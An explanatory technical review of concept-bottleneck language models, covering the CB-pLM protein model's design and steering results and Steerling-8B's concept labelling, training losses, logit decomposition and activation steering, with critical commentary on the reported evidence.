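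Sun's team does not compare CB-LLM with simpler ways of controlling text, and Bing and Shao's results also show why that matters. The team compares CB-LLM with a version of itself and with an ordinary fine-tuned model, which is marked "No" for steerability. The ordinary model has no units to set, but a user could still ask it for a sports story, or a developer could train it with the label written at the start of each text, a method known since 2019 as CTRL. In Bing and Shao's four-attribute test, with the same base model for both methods, CTRL reached an average accuracy of 68.3% on a combination missing from training, compared with 61.5% for their concept-based model. Unlike the named units, though, CTRL's label does not explain individual words.

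## CB-pLM: concept control in protein language models

CB-LLM's steerability scores depend on a classifier, which gave a high score to unreadable text. Proteins avoid much of this problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string over a twenty-letter alphabet, and simple arithmetic on the string gives many of its properties. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of letters that are F, W or Y. A program can label millions of training proteins this way without judgement calls, and after an intervention it can recompute the property to check whether it changed.

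Ismail and colleagues built on this in CB-pLM (Concept Bottleneck Protein Language Model). They trained their models from scratch with the concept layer in place, whereas Sun's team added concepts to an already trained Llama 3. The training proteins came from two public databases, UniRef50 and SWISS-PROT, and the team labelled them with 718 concepts. Fourteen are properties that a program computes from the protein's sequence, such as electric charge, molecular weight and aromaticity. The other 704 come from SWISS-PROT's annotations and cover the protein's location in the cell (162 concepts), its cluster of similar proteins (159), the biological processes it takes part in (140), its molecular function (106), and the species or wider group it comes from (137).

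A computed label is exact, but the formula behind it may be crude. For example, the "helix fraction" is the share of six particular amino acids in the sequence, calculated without checking whether the folded protein contains any helices.

### One set of concepts for the whole protein

CB-pLM is a masked language model. It learns by predicting a hidden quarter of the amino acids in each protein from the visible ones on both sides. To generate, it hides some amino acids in an existing protein and fills in the gaps. It therefore edits proteins, whereas Llama writes text from left to right.

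The concept module reads a special token at the start of the sequence, whose hidden state $h_0$ summarises the whole protein. From $h_0$, a small network predicts a value $\hat{c}_i$ for each of the 718 concepts. Each value scales a learned vector of two numbers, and these vectors joined end to end are the named part. A second network turns the hidden state at each position $t$ into an unnamed vector $\tilde{h}_t$. A single linear layer reads both parts, so the logits for a hidden letter at position $t$ are

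$$\ell_t = \sum_{i=1}^{718} \hat{c}_i \, w_i + V \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $w_i$ lists the effect of concept $i$ on each letter, and $V$ holds the weights of the unnamed part.

The sum over concepts doesn't depend on $t$, so turning up aromaticity raises the logits of F, W and Y by the same amounts at every hidden position. The unnamed part determines where in the protein those letters fit. This lets the model have one control for the whole sequence and still predict letter by letter.

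It also limits what some concepts can do. In a single pass, a concept can only change the overall mix of letters. That is enough for aromaticity, which depends only on the mix. Whether a protein comes from rice or sits in a cell membrane also depends on the order of the letters, which the concept's own term can't influence. Because 718 lists of twenty numbers can't all be independent, some concepts must have effects that combinations of other concepts could reproduce.

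The small alphabet makes the weights readable, with about 14,000 between concepts and amino acids, compared with half a million for CB-LLM's four AGnews units. In the smallest model, the charge concepts have negative weights on the acidic amino acids D and E and positive weights on the basic ones, R and K. The weight on H, histidine, is more positive for charge at pH 6 than at pH 7, as expected from its chemistry. Other weights are wrong. The molecular weight concept has a negative weight on W, the heaviest amino acid, so asking for a heavier protein makes W less likely. Ismail and colleagues suspect a bias in the data, since W is rare and its frequency may vary with protein length.

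### Training the named part

The objective has the same three terms as their earlier image model, with the token loss applied to the hidden letters. For the concept loss, the team takes the difference between each concept's label and the model's prediction, squares it, and averages the squares over all the concepts. It first rescales real-valued concepts to run from 0 to 1.

Most proteins lack labels for most concepts, so the training loss leaves out the missing labels. Concepts compete under CB-LLM's softmax but not in CB-pLM, so a protein can be human, carry a positive charge and have several functions at once.

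Ismail's team chose independent training to prevent leakage, but it may also have helped control. The output head learns from the true concept values, which describe the whole protein, including the letters hidden from the model. If 12% of a protein is aromatic and hardly any of the visible letters are, several of the hidden ones must be. The concept values therefore contain information that the unnamed part can't get from the visible letters, so the output head can predict the hidden letters better by giving those values real weight.

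Users can check whether a concept lacks that weight without running an intervention. The team trained a deliberately bad model in which a poor rescaling of aromaticity made the concept very hard to learn. Its weights from aromaticity to the letters were all essentially zero, and setting the concept did not control the output. The check is mainly useful for ruling concepts out, because a concept with zero weight can't affect the letters, but a large weight doesn't guarantee a useful effect.

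### Choosing which letters to rewrite

The team changes only 5% of a protein's letters at a time, up to 25, so it matters which ones the model rewrites. To raise a property, the program should hide the letters that hold it down. The obvious method hides each letter in turn and watches how the predicted concept changes, but that takes one run of the model per letter. Ismail's team approximates it for all letters at once with a gradient, which measures how the prediction responds to small changes in the input:

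$$A_t = (T_{x_t} - T_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \nabla_{T_{x_t}} \hat{c}_i$$

$T_{x_t}$ is the vector for the letter at position $t$, and $T_{\text{mask}}$ is the vector for a hidden letter. The score $A_t$ estimates how much the letter adds to concept $i$. To raise the concept, the program hides the letters with the lowest scores, sets the concept to its maximum and lets the model fill the gaps. To lower it, the program hides the letters with the highest scores and sets the concept to its minimum.

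On a sample of 50 proteins, this moved the targeted property by 0.044 on average, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the training data. Hiding letters at random moved it by 0.022. The slow method reached 0.046, so the approximation loses about 5% of the effect but runs about a hundred times faster. Random hiding worked much better for increases (0.031) than for decreases (0.013), probably because lowering a property like aromaticity requires hiding an F, W or Y, which a random choice will usually miss.

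### How far the properties moved

For comparison, the team trained two models of a more common type on the same data. C-pLM receives the concept values as extra input, much as CTRL receives a label at the start of a text. CC-pLM also receives these values and learns to predict the concepts. Either model can learn to ignore the concept values it receives.

The main test covered the fourteen computed properties. For each property, the team tried to raise its value in the 10,000 held-out proteins where it was lowest and lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest, generating one new sequence per protein. Accuracy is the share of new sequences in which the property moved in the intended direction.

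| | Accuracy, 24M parameters | Average change | Accuracy, 150M parameters | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-pLM | 75.9% | 0.013 | 69.4% | 0.016 |
| CC-pLM | 81.7% | 0.013 | 80.4% | 0.013 |
| CB-pLM | 97.4% | 0.049 | 98.1% | 0.047 |

CB-pLM moves the property in the right direction almost every time, and about three times as far as the other models. With 25% of the letters hidden instead of 5%, the 24-million-parameter CB-pLM moved properties by 0.165, against 0.062 for the better alternative. Over three rounds of feeding its output back in, CB-pLM also moved properties further each time, which the other models failed to do.

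Ismail and colleagues put chance at about 50%, but the true figure is probably higher. A protein with extremely low aromaticity has more room to go up than down, so rewriting some of its letters will tend to raise the value even if the concept has no effect. The choice of letters to rewrite also raises the chance figure. If the program hides ten aromatic letters to lower aromaticity, almost any replacement will lower it. A fairer baseline would hide the same letters and leave the concept unchanged.

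The factor of three also reflects both CB-pLM's design and its method of choosing which letters to hide, because C-pLM's letters were chosen at random. With random hiding, CB-pLM moved properties by 0.022 in the smaller test, about 1.7 times C-pLM's 0.013, although the two figures come from different proteins. CC-pLM chose its letters by gradient and still moved properties by only 0.013. That supports the bottleneck design, but CC-pLM's gradients may have been a poor way to choose letters, because a model that receives the concept values as input can learn to predict them by copying that input instead of inferring them from the letters.

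The properties also differed widely in ways the average doesn't show. Isoelectric point, the acidity at which a protein has no net charge, moved by up to about a quarter of its range, while the others moved by about 5% or less. Molecular weight hardly moved because it depends mostly on a protein's length, and the model replaces letters without adding any.

The team tried to control both charge at pH 7 and GRAVY, the average tendency of a protein's amino acids to repel water, by intervening on one and then the other. CB-pLM moved both in the intended direction 94% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance, and did 34% better than the next-best model. Two independent interventions that each succeed 98% of the time would both succeed 96% of the time, so the second change did little to undo the first.

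When Ismail and colleagues changed one property and measured all fourteen, the others shifted in a pattern that largely matched the correlations among natural proteins. They take this as a sign that the model has learned real relationships. A designer who wants to change one property may therefore have to accept changes in others.

Neither larger version of CB-pLM controlled concepts better than the smallest one on either measure. The version with 650 million parameters reached 92.3% accuracy and a change of 0.032, and the version with 3 billion reached 97.2% and 0.043.

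### Perplexity and the missing downstream results

The table gives each model's perplexity on the team's test set of 10,000 antibodies. The vocabulary has 33 tokens (the amino acids plus some special symbols), so a model that gave every token equal probability would score 33.

| Perplexity | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER, no concepts | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2, no concepts | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
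| C-pLM | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| CC-pLM | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| CB-pLM | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

CB-pLM beats ESM2, a widely used protein model, at all three sizes they share. Compared with LBSTER, the ordinary model whose design and training recipe Ismail's team followed, CB-pLM has about half the perplexity at 24 million parameters but 8% more at 150 million. C-pLM and CC-pLM also do far better than LBSTER at the smaller size, so CB-pLM's advantage there probably comes from something all three share, such as the training data or the concept labels, rather than from the bottleneck. At 150 million parameters, CB-pLM's perplexity is 22% higher than C-pLM's. But C-pLM received the antibodies' true computed properties as input, which reveal information about the hidden letters, while CB-pLM had to predict those properties.

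These figures are consistent with the claim that the concept layer reduces performance only slightly, but they don't isolate the layer's effect. That would require training the same model on the same data without the layer and comparing the two on more than antibodies. Ismail and colleagues state in the abstract that CB-pLM matches ordinary protein models on downstream tasks, such as predicting a protein's function, but they report no results for these tasks.

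### Redesigning siltuximab

Siltuximab, an approved antibody drug, has a large water-repelling patch on its surface, which tends to make antibodies less soluble and more likely to clump. The team tried to lower its GRAVY score, a measure of hydrophobicity, with at most five changes to the sequence, and compared CB-pLM with five other methods. CB-pLM produced the second-largest shift, behind LaMBO-2, which was trained specifically to reduce GRAVY. This is a strong result for a model with 718 concepts and no special training on this task.

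Ismail and colleagues cite the possibility of real-world experiments as a reason for working on proteins, but they report only computational checks of their designs. They predicted each design's folded shape with one program and computed surface properties from that shape with another. CB-pLM's designs were among the least disrupted, but designs scored better the closer they stayed to siltuximab, and the final filter kept only those within 5% of its surface values. This is an odd standard when the surface patch was the reason for the redesign. GRAVY is an average over the whole sequence, so it can fall while the patch remains.

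Others could run such tests because the developers have released the 24-million-parameter model. Their package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a tool that lets users ask a chatbot to make a sequence less water-repelling.

### From proteins to ordinary text

The architecture should carry over to ordinary text. Ismail and colleagues sketch a version that writes from left to right, in which the concept module reads the hidden state at each position and the named and unnamed parts together predict the next token. They say the move would require only a new dataset, vocabulary and list of concepts.

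Text concepts are harder to define than a protein property such as aromaticity. Aromaticity depends on a protein's mix of amino acids, so adding phenylalanine (F) increases it by definition. A story's topic doesn't depend on its mix of tokens in the same way, and adding "goal" to a sentence may make it worse without making it more about sport. People and labelling software can also disagree about whether a story is about business or sport, and no formula can settle it.

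No formula can determine whether a protein looks like it came from rice, so the team had to train a classifier to test control of that concept. They set the rice concept to ten times its highest normal value and gave the model proteins from other species. The classifier, which was 98% accurate on natural proteins, labelled most of the new sequences as rice. But it may have been responding to a shift in the mix of amino acids, which the concept changes directly. The same doubt applies to the classifier that Sun and colleagues used to score CB-LLM. Even in the main protein tests, the CB-pLM team relied on a second language model to judge whether the edited sequences still looked natural.

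CB-pLM also had an easier task than a model that writes text. In the main test, it kept 95% of a real protein and could choose which amino acids to replace, so most of the sequence was already sound. The closest equivalent in text would be revising a few words of a finished article, whereas CB-LLM had to write 100 tokens with no prompt.

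## Steerling-8B: how 33,732 named concepts are built into a model

CB-LLM has at most fourteen named units and CB-pLM has 718, while Steerling-8B has 33,732. Steerling-8B also has to generate ordinary prose, code and mathematics, for which no formula supplies the concept labels. Its developer, Guide Labs, released the weights in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June. The company trained the model from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens with the concept layer already in place, so it had to list the concepts and label all the training text before training began. Nearly all published figures about how the model was built come from the company.

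### Filling in text block by block

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks, whereas most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. For each training text, a program picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special mask token with probability $t$. The model then has to recover the hidden tokens from the visible ones, which make up most of the text at $t = 0.1$ but only about a tenth of it at $t = 0.9$. CB-pLM learned in a similar way, but always with a quarter of the letters hidden. To write new text, the program starts with a row of mask tokens and replaces them in any order.

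In a standard diffusion model, every position can draw on every other one, so the program has to redo the whole computation each time it fills in a blank. Madsen and colleagues avoid this with a design they call causal diffusion, which divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens. Each position can draw only on its own block and earlier ones. Finished blocks never change, so the program can store its results for them, as it does with an ordinary left-to-right model. An earlier method, block diffusion, uses the same pattern but trains on both a clean and a masked copy of every text, which roughly doubles the computation. Guide Labs trains on one copy and draws a separate noise level for each block.

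In the company's benchmark tests, the program fills one position per run, the one where the model is most confident. A 64-token block therefore takes 64 runs, as many as an ordinary model needs.

Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because a concept usually spans several tokens, and a model that fills a block in any order can put a concept where it fits. Researchers can also mask a word to test what the model would have written without it, because the model saw masked words throughout its training. The concept layer doesn't require diffusion, and Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) added it to both left-to-right and diffusion models in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*.

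### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts covered web pages, program code and mathematical proofs. Sun's team had four topics for news, and a published dictionary of 40,000 frequent English words had no entries for ideas that take a paragraph to express. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes the system Guide Labs built to produce its own list.

Steerling-8B's developers started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, code and mathematics, and split them into 44 million chunks of whole sentences. Chunks are about 150 tokens long, or 256 for code and mathematics. A 24-billion-parameter language model from Mistral AI then wrote 10 to 15 short, free-form tags for each chunk. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

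Many of these tags meant nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The team turned each tag into a vector, so that tags with similar meanings lay close together, and sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the team discarded the 17,443 clusters that scored too low. The same model wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each of the remaining 62,557. Merging near-duplicates over several rounds left about 33,600 concepts. The other 126 come from fixed lists the team wrote: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and 8 related to alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

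Monson and colleagues show how tags became concepts in two passages, one about the Mesopotamian goddess Inanna and one about the orbits of moons. Four of their ten examples show how much meaning can shift on the way:

| Tag | Name of the concept | Description of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| mesopotamian-mythology | Ancient Mesopotamian studies | History, literature, mythology of ancient Mesopotamia |
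| goddess-suitors | Divine Feminine Figures | Divine feminine attributes and symbolic representations |
| icy-satellites | Planetary moons | Natural satellites with icy compositions |
| tidal-dissipation | Gravitational effects | Energy loss due to tidal forces |

The first is a good match. In the second, the suitors are a farmer and a god who compete for Inanna, but their tag ended up under a concept about goddesses. The last two names are broader than their descriptions. Someone who turned up "Gravitational effects" to get text about falling objects might get text about tides. These mismatches arise before training begins, so a unit can learn its labels perfectly and still have a misleading name.

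The 44 million chunks were only a sample of the corpus. To label all 1.5 trillion tokens, the team trained a much smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and ran it on about 11 billion. At each stage, a language model rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks, from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's labels, which Steerling-8B's units learned from, 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, since it means the concept is at least minimally present. People who rated small samples of the tags and derived concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher than the language model did.

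The list also covers some subjects in far more detail than others. When the team sorted the concepts by US Library of Congress subject headings, 38% fell under science, and three branches of mathematics alone had more than 3,700. Only about 80 named units are for tone, so users have far fewer units for steering tone than for steering mathematical content. Madsen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the training corpus, but they sampled documents evenly across categories, whereas about 84% of the tokens in the model's main training run were web text or synthetic rewrites of it.

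### Testing the names on people

A language model can write a fluent name for a group of tags that have nothing in common, and another language model might approve it. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people. For each concept $c$, they listed the words most typical of the chunks labelled with it, ranking each word $w$ by its lift:

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

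If "wicket" were 500 times as common in chunks labelled "cricket" as in the corpus as a whole, its lift would be 500.

In the first round, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the names. They wrote a name for each list and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of these ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 and 17% were 1 or 2. In the second round, eight people rated how well several candidate names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from and without rating any name they had written themselves.

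| Candidate name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Written by another person in the first round | 3.50 | 402 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| Name of a concept from a nearby library heading | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

The generated names scored better than the human ones. They also scored far better than the wrong ones, so the raters were judging how well the names fit. In a direct comparison, a generated name beat a human name with probability 0.62.

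The language model had an easier task than the people, because it wrote each name after seeing 50 to 100 of the cluster's tags, while they had only the word list. But the raters judged how well each name fitted that word list, which should have favoured the people. The study's small size is a more serious limit. The second round covered 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list, and Madsen and colleagues call the study a pilot that doesn't certify every concept. The study also tested names against labelled text and didn't involve Steerling-8B, so a unit in the model might still respond to something other than its name.

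### Three parts that add up to the hidden state

At each position, Steerling-8B computes a hidden state $h$, and the concept module splits it into three parts before it reaches the output head. Two small networks, $f$ and $g$, read $h$ and produce a value for every named and unnamed unit. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps each value between 0 and 1:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h))$$

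The list $k$ has 33,732 values, one for each named unit. The list $u$ has three times as many, about 101,000. In a smaller model, making $u$ five times as long as $k$ instead of three brought no measurable gain. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes what some of the unnamed units respond to. Each value is computed separately, so one concept's value can rise without lowering the others, unlike under CB-LLM's softmax.

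Every unit also has a learned vector as long as $h$, which Madsen and colleagues call its embedding. Write $K_i$ for the embedding of named unit $i$ and $U_j$ for that of unnamed unit $j$. The named part $\hat{k}$ and the unnamed part $\hat{u}$ are sums of embeddings, each scaled by its unit's value, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left:

$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

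The output head receives the sum of the three, $\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$. With $W_y$ as the head's row of weights for token $y$, the token's logit splits into one term per unit, plus one for the residual:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i \,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j \,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

In CB-LLM, each named unit has its own weight for every token. With 33,732 concepts and 100,281 tokens, that would take about 3.4 billion weights, nearly half the size of the whole model. Steerling-8B stores only an embedding $K_i$ for each concept and computes its weight on token $y$ as $K_i \cdot W_y$. There are three times as many unnamed units, so to save space the team builds their embeddings from combinations of 256 shared vectors, which takes about a fifteenth of the storage. Late in training, the team limited each position to its 32 most active named units and 128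 most active unnamed ones, so the explanation of a logit includes at most 160 concepts plus the residual.

### The four losses

The training objective adds four losses, each with a weight:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}} L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{indep}} L_{\text{indep}}$$

The language modelling loss $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual token loss, computed from $\bar{h}$ at the masked positions.

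The concept loss has to deal with a gap in the labels. The annotator marks which concepts occur in a chunk but not at which tokens. The loss therefore combines a unit's values across the masked tokens of a chunk into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Suppose a chunk has three masked tokens and the "sport" unit takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 on them. The probability that none of them is about sport is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, so the probability that at least one is about sport is 0.712. The loss is −log 0.712 = 0.34 if the chunk has the label "sport" and −log 0.288 = 1.24 if it doesn't.

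With more tokens, the rule penalizes even faint activity when the concept is absent. A chunk of 150 tokens with half of them masked has 75 values to combine. If the unit's value were 0.01 at each of them, the combined probability would be 0.53. Getting that down to 1% requires values near 0.0001 at every token. When the concept is present, a single high value is enough, and the loss doesn't depend on where it falls. A "sport" unit could satisfy it by being active only on the final full stop of every sports story, so this loss alone doesn't make a unit a reliable guide to which words express a concept.

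The loss also treats a concept as absent when its label is missing. Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs describe a missing label as "unknown" rather than negative, but the formula penalises a unit for being active wherever there is no label. If the annotator overlooks a contract dispute in a football story, training pushes the unit for contract disputes to stay inactive there. The CB-pLM team avoided this by leaving missing labels out of the loss.

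Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002 on text held out from training, but this is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In its own test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, whatever the text, would score about 0.0023. A better measure is the AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts, which Guide Labs reports in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). AUC is the chance that a detector scores a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The result is strong, although the correct answers presumably came from the annotator too.

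The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed units to fill in what the named ones leave out. Let $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ be the named part computed from the labels instead of the model's predictions. The target for the unnamed part is the rest of the hidden state, and the loss is the average squared distance from it:

$$\hat{u}^{\text{true}} = h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}, \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = \text{average of } \lVert \hat{u} - \hat{u}^{\text{true}} \rVert^2$$

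Madsen and colleagues say that the residual is zero when the unnamed part reaches this target. That is true only if the named part also matches the labels. Substituting $h = \hat{k}^{\text{true}} + \hat{u}^{\text{true}}$ into the definition of the residual gives

$$\varepsilon = (\hat{k}^{\text{true}} - \hat{k}) + (\hat{u}^{\text{true}} - \hat{u})$$

The residual is therefore the sum of the two parts' errors. It can contain named concepts because the two losses differ in where they require a concept to be present. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ contains the full "sport" embedding at every token of a sports story, but the concept loss only requires the unit to be active at one of them. Wherever the unit stays near 0, the "sport" embedding ends up in the residual even if the unnamed part is perfectly trained. The head still receives the embedding, but the explanation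 lists it as unexplained.

The independence loss discourages the unnamed part from repeating what the named part contains. Take all the masked tokens in a batch, and subtract the average from the named parts and from the unnamed parts. Put the results in two tables, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, with one row per token. With $M$ masked tokens and $d$ numbers in each hidden state,

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2 (M-1)} \lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \rVert^2$$

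Each entry of $\Psi^\top \Phi$ measures whether one number in the named part rises and falls with one number in the unnamed part, and the loss adds up the squares of all the entries. This loss therefore penalises the earlier example, in which the named vector (1, 0) and the unnamed vector (0, 1) satisfied the orthogonality loss, because both vectors change sign when sport is absent.

Like CB-LLM's linear classifier, the loss would miss a concept revealed only by the product of two unnamed units. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear test because the output head is linear, but the softmax could still let such a pattern affect the output. The loss also can't stop a "sport" unit from encoding gender, because it compares the named part only with the unnamed part.

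### True labels first, then the model's own

At the start of training, the named units' values are close to random, so the output head would learn to ignore the named part if it received them. Madsen and colleagues therefore use teacher forcing. They replace the predicted named part with $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ always at first, then gradually less often. They treat the unnamed part the same way, using $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ as its true value.

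Teacher forcing also limits leakage, for the same reason that independent training does. Independent training uses true labels throughout, but Guide Labs phases them out so that the head learns to rely on the model's own predictions:

| | Main training | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.2 trillion | 150 billion |
| Typical share of tokens masked | rises from 20% to 80% | any share, equally likely |
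| Chance of using true labels | falls from 100% to 50% | falls from 50% to 0 |
| Dropout rate for the residual | 10% | 30% |

Dropout randomly removes something during training so that a model can't depend on it too heavily. Here it pushes the model to route its predictions through the units. The two trends have opposite effects on leakage. More dropout makes the head rely more on the units, while fewer true labels make it easier for the language modelling loss to push extra information into their values. Mid-training also includes short phases that teach the model to respond to steering.

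The independence loss stayed low until the last third of the main run, when it rose sharply, which means that the named and unnamed parts had begun to overlap. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking and reduced use of true labels, whose schedules reached their hardest settings at about the same time, so it is unclear from this run how much each contributed. Their earlier tests on smaller models had not revealed the problem. In mid-training they added a second term, which also keeps the residual independent of the named part, and the loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546.

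### Why the split is always exact

Madsen and colleagues stress that the split of each logit is exact, with no approximation. This follows from the definition of the residual. When training neither drops nor replaces anything, which is also the case in ordinary use,

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

The three parts add up to the original hidden state $h$ by definition, because the named and unnamed parts cancel. The output head therefore receives $h$, and its logit for any token is the sum of the three parts' contributions.

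The argument doesn't depend on what the units mean. Here is an invented case with only two numbers in the hidden state. Let $h = (3, 2)$, and let the head's weights for "goal" be (1, 1), so the logit is 5. The "sport" unit has the value 0.9 and one unnamed unit has the value 0.5, with the embedding (1, 3). Compare two possible embeddings for "sport", one that training might have learned and one picked at random:

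| Contribution to the logit of "goal" | "Sport" embedding (2, 0) | "Sport" embedding (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Named part | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed part | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Residual | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both splits are exact, and the random embedding even appears to explain more of the prediction, because the residual absorbs any mismatch. Exactness therefore follows from how the split is calculated, and showing that the units mean something requires other evidence.

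An unsteered Steerling-8B therefore doesn't pass its predictions through the named units the way Koh's x-ray model does. If Koh's model wrongly detects a bone spur, the grade changes, but if Steerling-8B's "sport" unit is wrong, the residual makes up the difference and the next token is the same. The version that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no residual, so its output head received only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ and an error in either part could change the output. Madsen and colleagues later found that leaving the residual out made models noticeably less capable, so they kept it.

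The residual also affects interventions. Suppose someone changes the "sport" unit in the first column from 0.9 to 0. If the program keeps the original residual, the logit falls by 1.8, as expected from the table. If it recomputes the residual from the new value, the residual rises by 1.8 and the logit stays at 5. A program that edits units directly must therefore compute the residual before the edit and keep it unchanged. Guide Labs' steering method mainly changes the hidden state instead.

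### Training on the explanation

Guide Labs trains its model on some of the same signals it uses to judge the model's interpretability. A unit that learns to match its label will do well on a test of that match, even if it doesn't affect what the model writes. The version of CB-LLM without adversarial training had this problem. It is a greater concern for Steerling-8B because the head receives the same hidden state whatever values the units take. Only the dropout and the substitution of true labels during training push the head to rely on the named part.

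The best evidence against the worry comes from a test that the main training run did not directly optimise for. Each concept's embedding makes some tokens more likely, and Madsen and colleagues asked a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept boosts most match its name. A random sample of concepts averaged 3.73 at the end of the main run, even though none of the four losses links a concept's embedding to particular words. The embeddings had therefore come to boost related words because that helped with prediction. The average was 3.77 after mid-training, but this is weaker evidence because the steering phases had by then trained concepts to boost words typical of them.

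The company's broader answer is a definition. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B is meant to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The units in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | The concept module sits between the hidden state and the head |
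| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit to within a tolerance $\xi$ | The head is linear |
| Validity | Training has covered the kinds of edits that users make | Masked words, and concept values within their usual range |
| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the unit encodes | Atlas labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The units account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Reconstruction loss and dropout on the residual |

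Under this definition, the arithmetic of an explanation can be correct even when a concept's name is misleading. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender can meet the first three conditions but fail on interpretation. The random embedding in the table above would do the same, since its contribution of 2.7 correctly predicts the effect of switching the unit off while keeping the residual fixed.

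The case therefore depends mostly on interpretation, where the evidence is weakest. That evidence consists of the study of 34 names, the detection score against machine-made labels, and a language model's ratings of boosted words. The definition also leaves coverage flexible, because it sets no minimum for $\zeta$. Guide Labs reports that its concept module accounts for over 84% of the contributions to the model's logits, but that figure includes the unnamed units.

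None of the conditions covers how the hidden state $h$ arose. The split shows only what the last linear step does with $h$. If "sport" has a value of 0.9 because of the word "club" in the prompt, the split shows the 0.9 but not the cause. Ismail and colleagues address part of this with Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each input token raised a unit's value. The method moves the token's vector from the mask's vector to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effect of each step on the unit. The CB-pLM team used a one-step version of the same calculation to choose which amino acids to rewrite. With Integrated Gradients and the split together, a user can trace a word in the prompt to a concept and the concept to a word in the output.

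The scores rank the words by influence but don't show how dozens of layers combined them. They also depend on inputs that don't occur in training. Each token in training was either masked or visible, so the model saw only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, although Madsen and colleagues say that the path runs through states the model was trained on.

Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is transparent. The company's release post makes the broader claim that the model "can explain every token it produces", and presents the retrieved training data as what "drove the output". According to the technical report, the retrieval is a search for training chunks that resemble the output. It does not estimate whether the model would have written something else without them.

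## Steerling-8B: steering text by amplifying and suppressing concepts

Madsen and colleagues mostly steer by adding the embedding that the model learned for a concept to the hidden states, before those states reach the concept module and its named units. They call this amplification when it pushes the text towards the concept and suppression when it pushes the text away.

### Adding a concept to the hidden state

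The program divides the embedding $K_c$ of concept $c$ by its length to get a direction $e_c$ of length 1, and then adds a multiple of that direction to the hidden state:

$$\text{new } h_{t,l} = h_{t,l} + \gamma\, e_c \quad \text{for every layer } l \text{ from } L_{\text{inj}} \text{ to } 32$$

Here $t$ is a masked position, $l$ is one of the model's 32 layers, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. The program adds the vector at every layer from $L_{\text{inj}}$ onward. If it started at layer 25, it would add the vector eight times, and each later layer would work on a state that already contained the earlier additions. In CB-LLM, by contrast, a unit acts only on the logits, so no later layer can fit the surrounding words to the concept.

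The program adds the vector only at positions the model has not yet filled. Each block starts with all 64 positions masked, so all of them are steered. Each run of the model then fills one position, which is no longer steered, so the last run steers only one. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) presents this gradual reduction as a way to preserve text quality. The model also fills its most confident positions first, so a concept's words can appear where they fit best.

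The same strength has very different effects on different concepts, because some embeddings line up with the output head much better than others. Madsen and colleagues therefore set a single target $\tau$ for the largest effect on any token's logit, and compute the strength for each concept from it:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\text{peak}(e_c)}, \qquad \text{peak}(e_c) = \max_y \; e_c \cdot W_y$$

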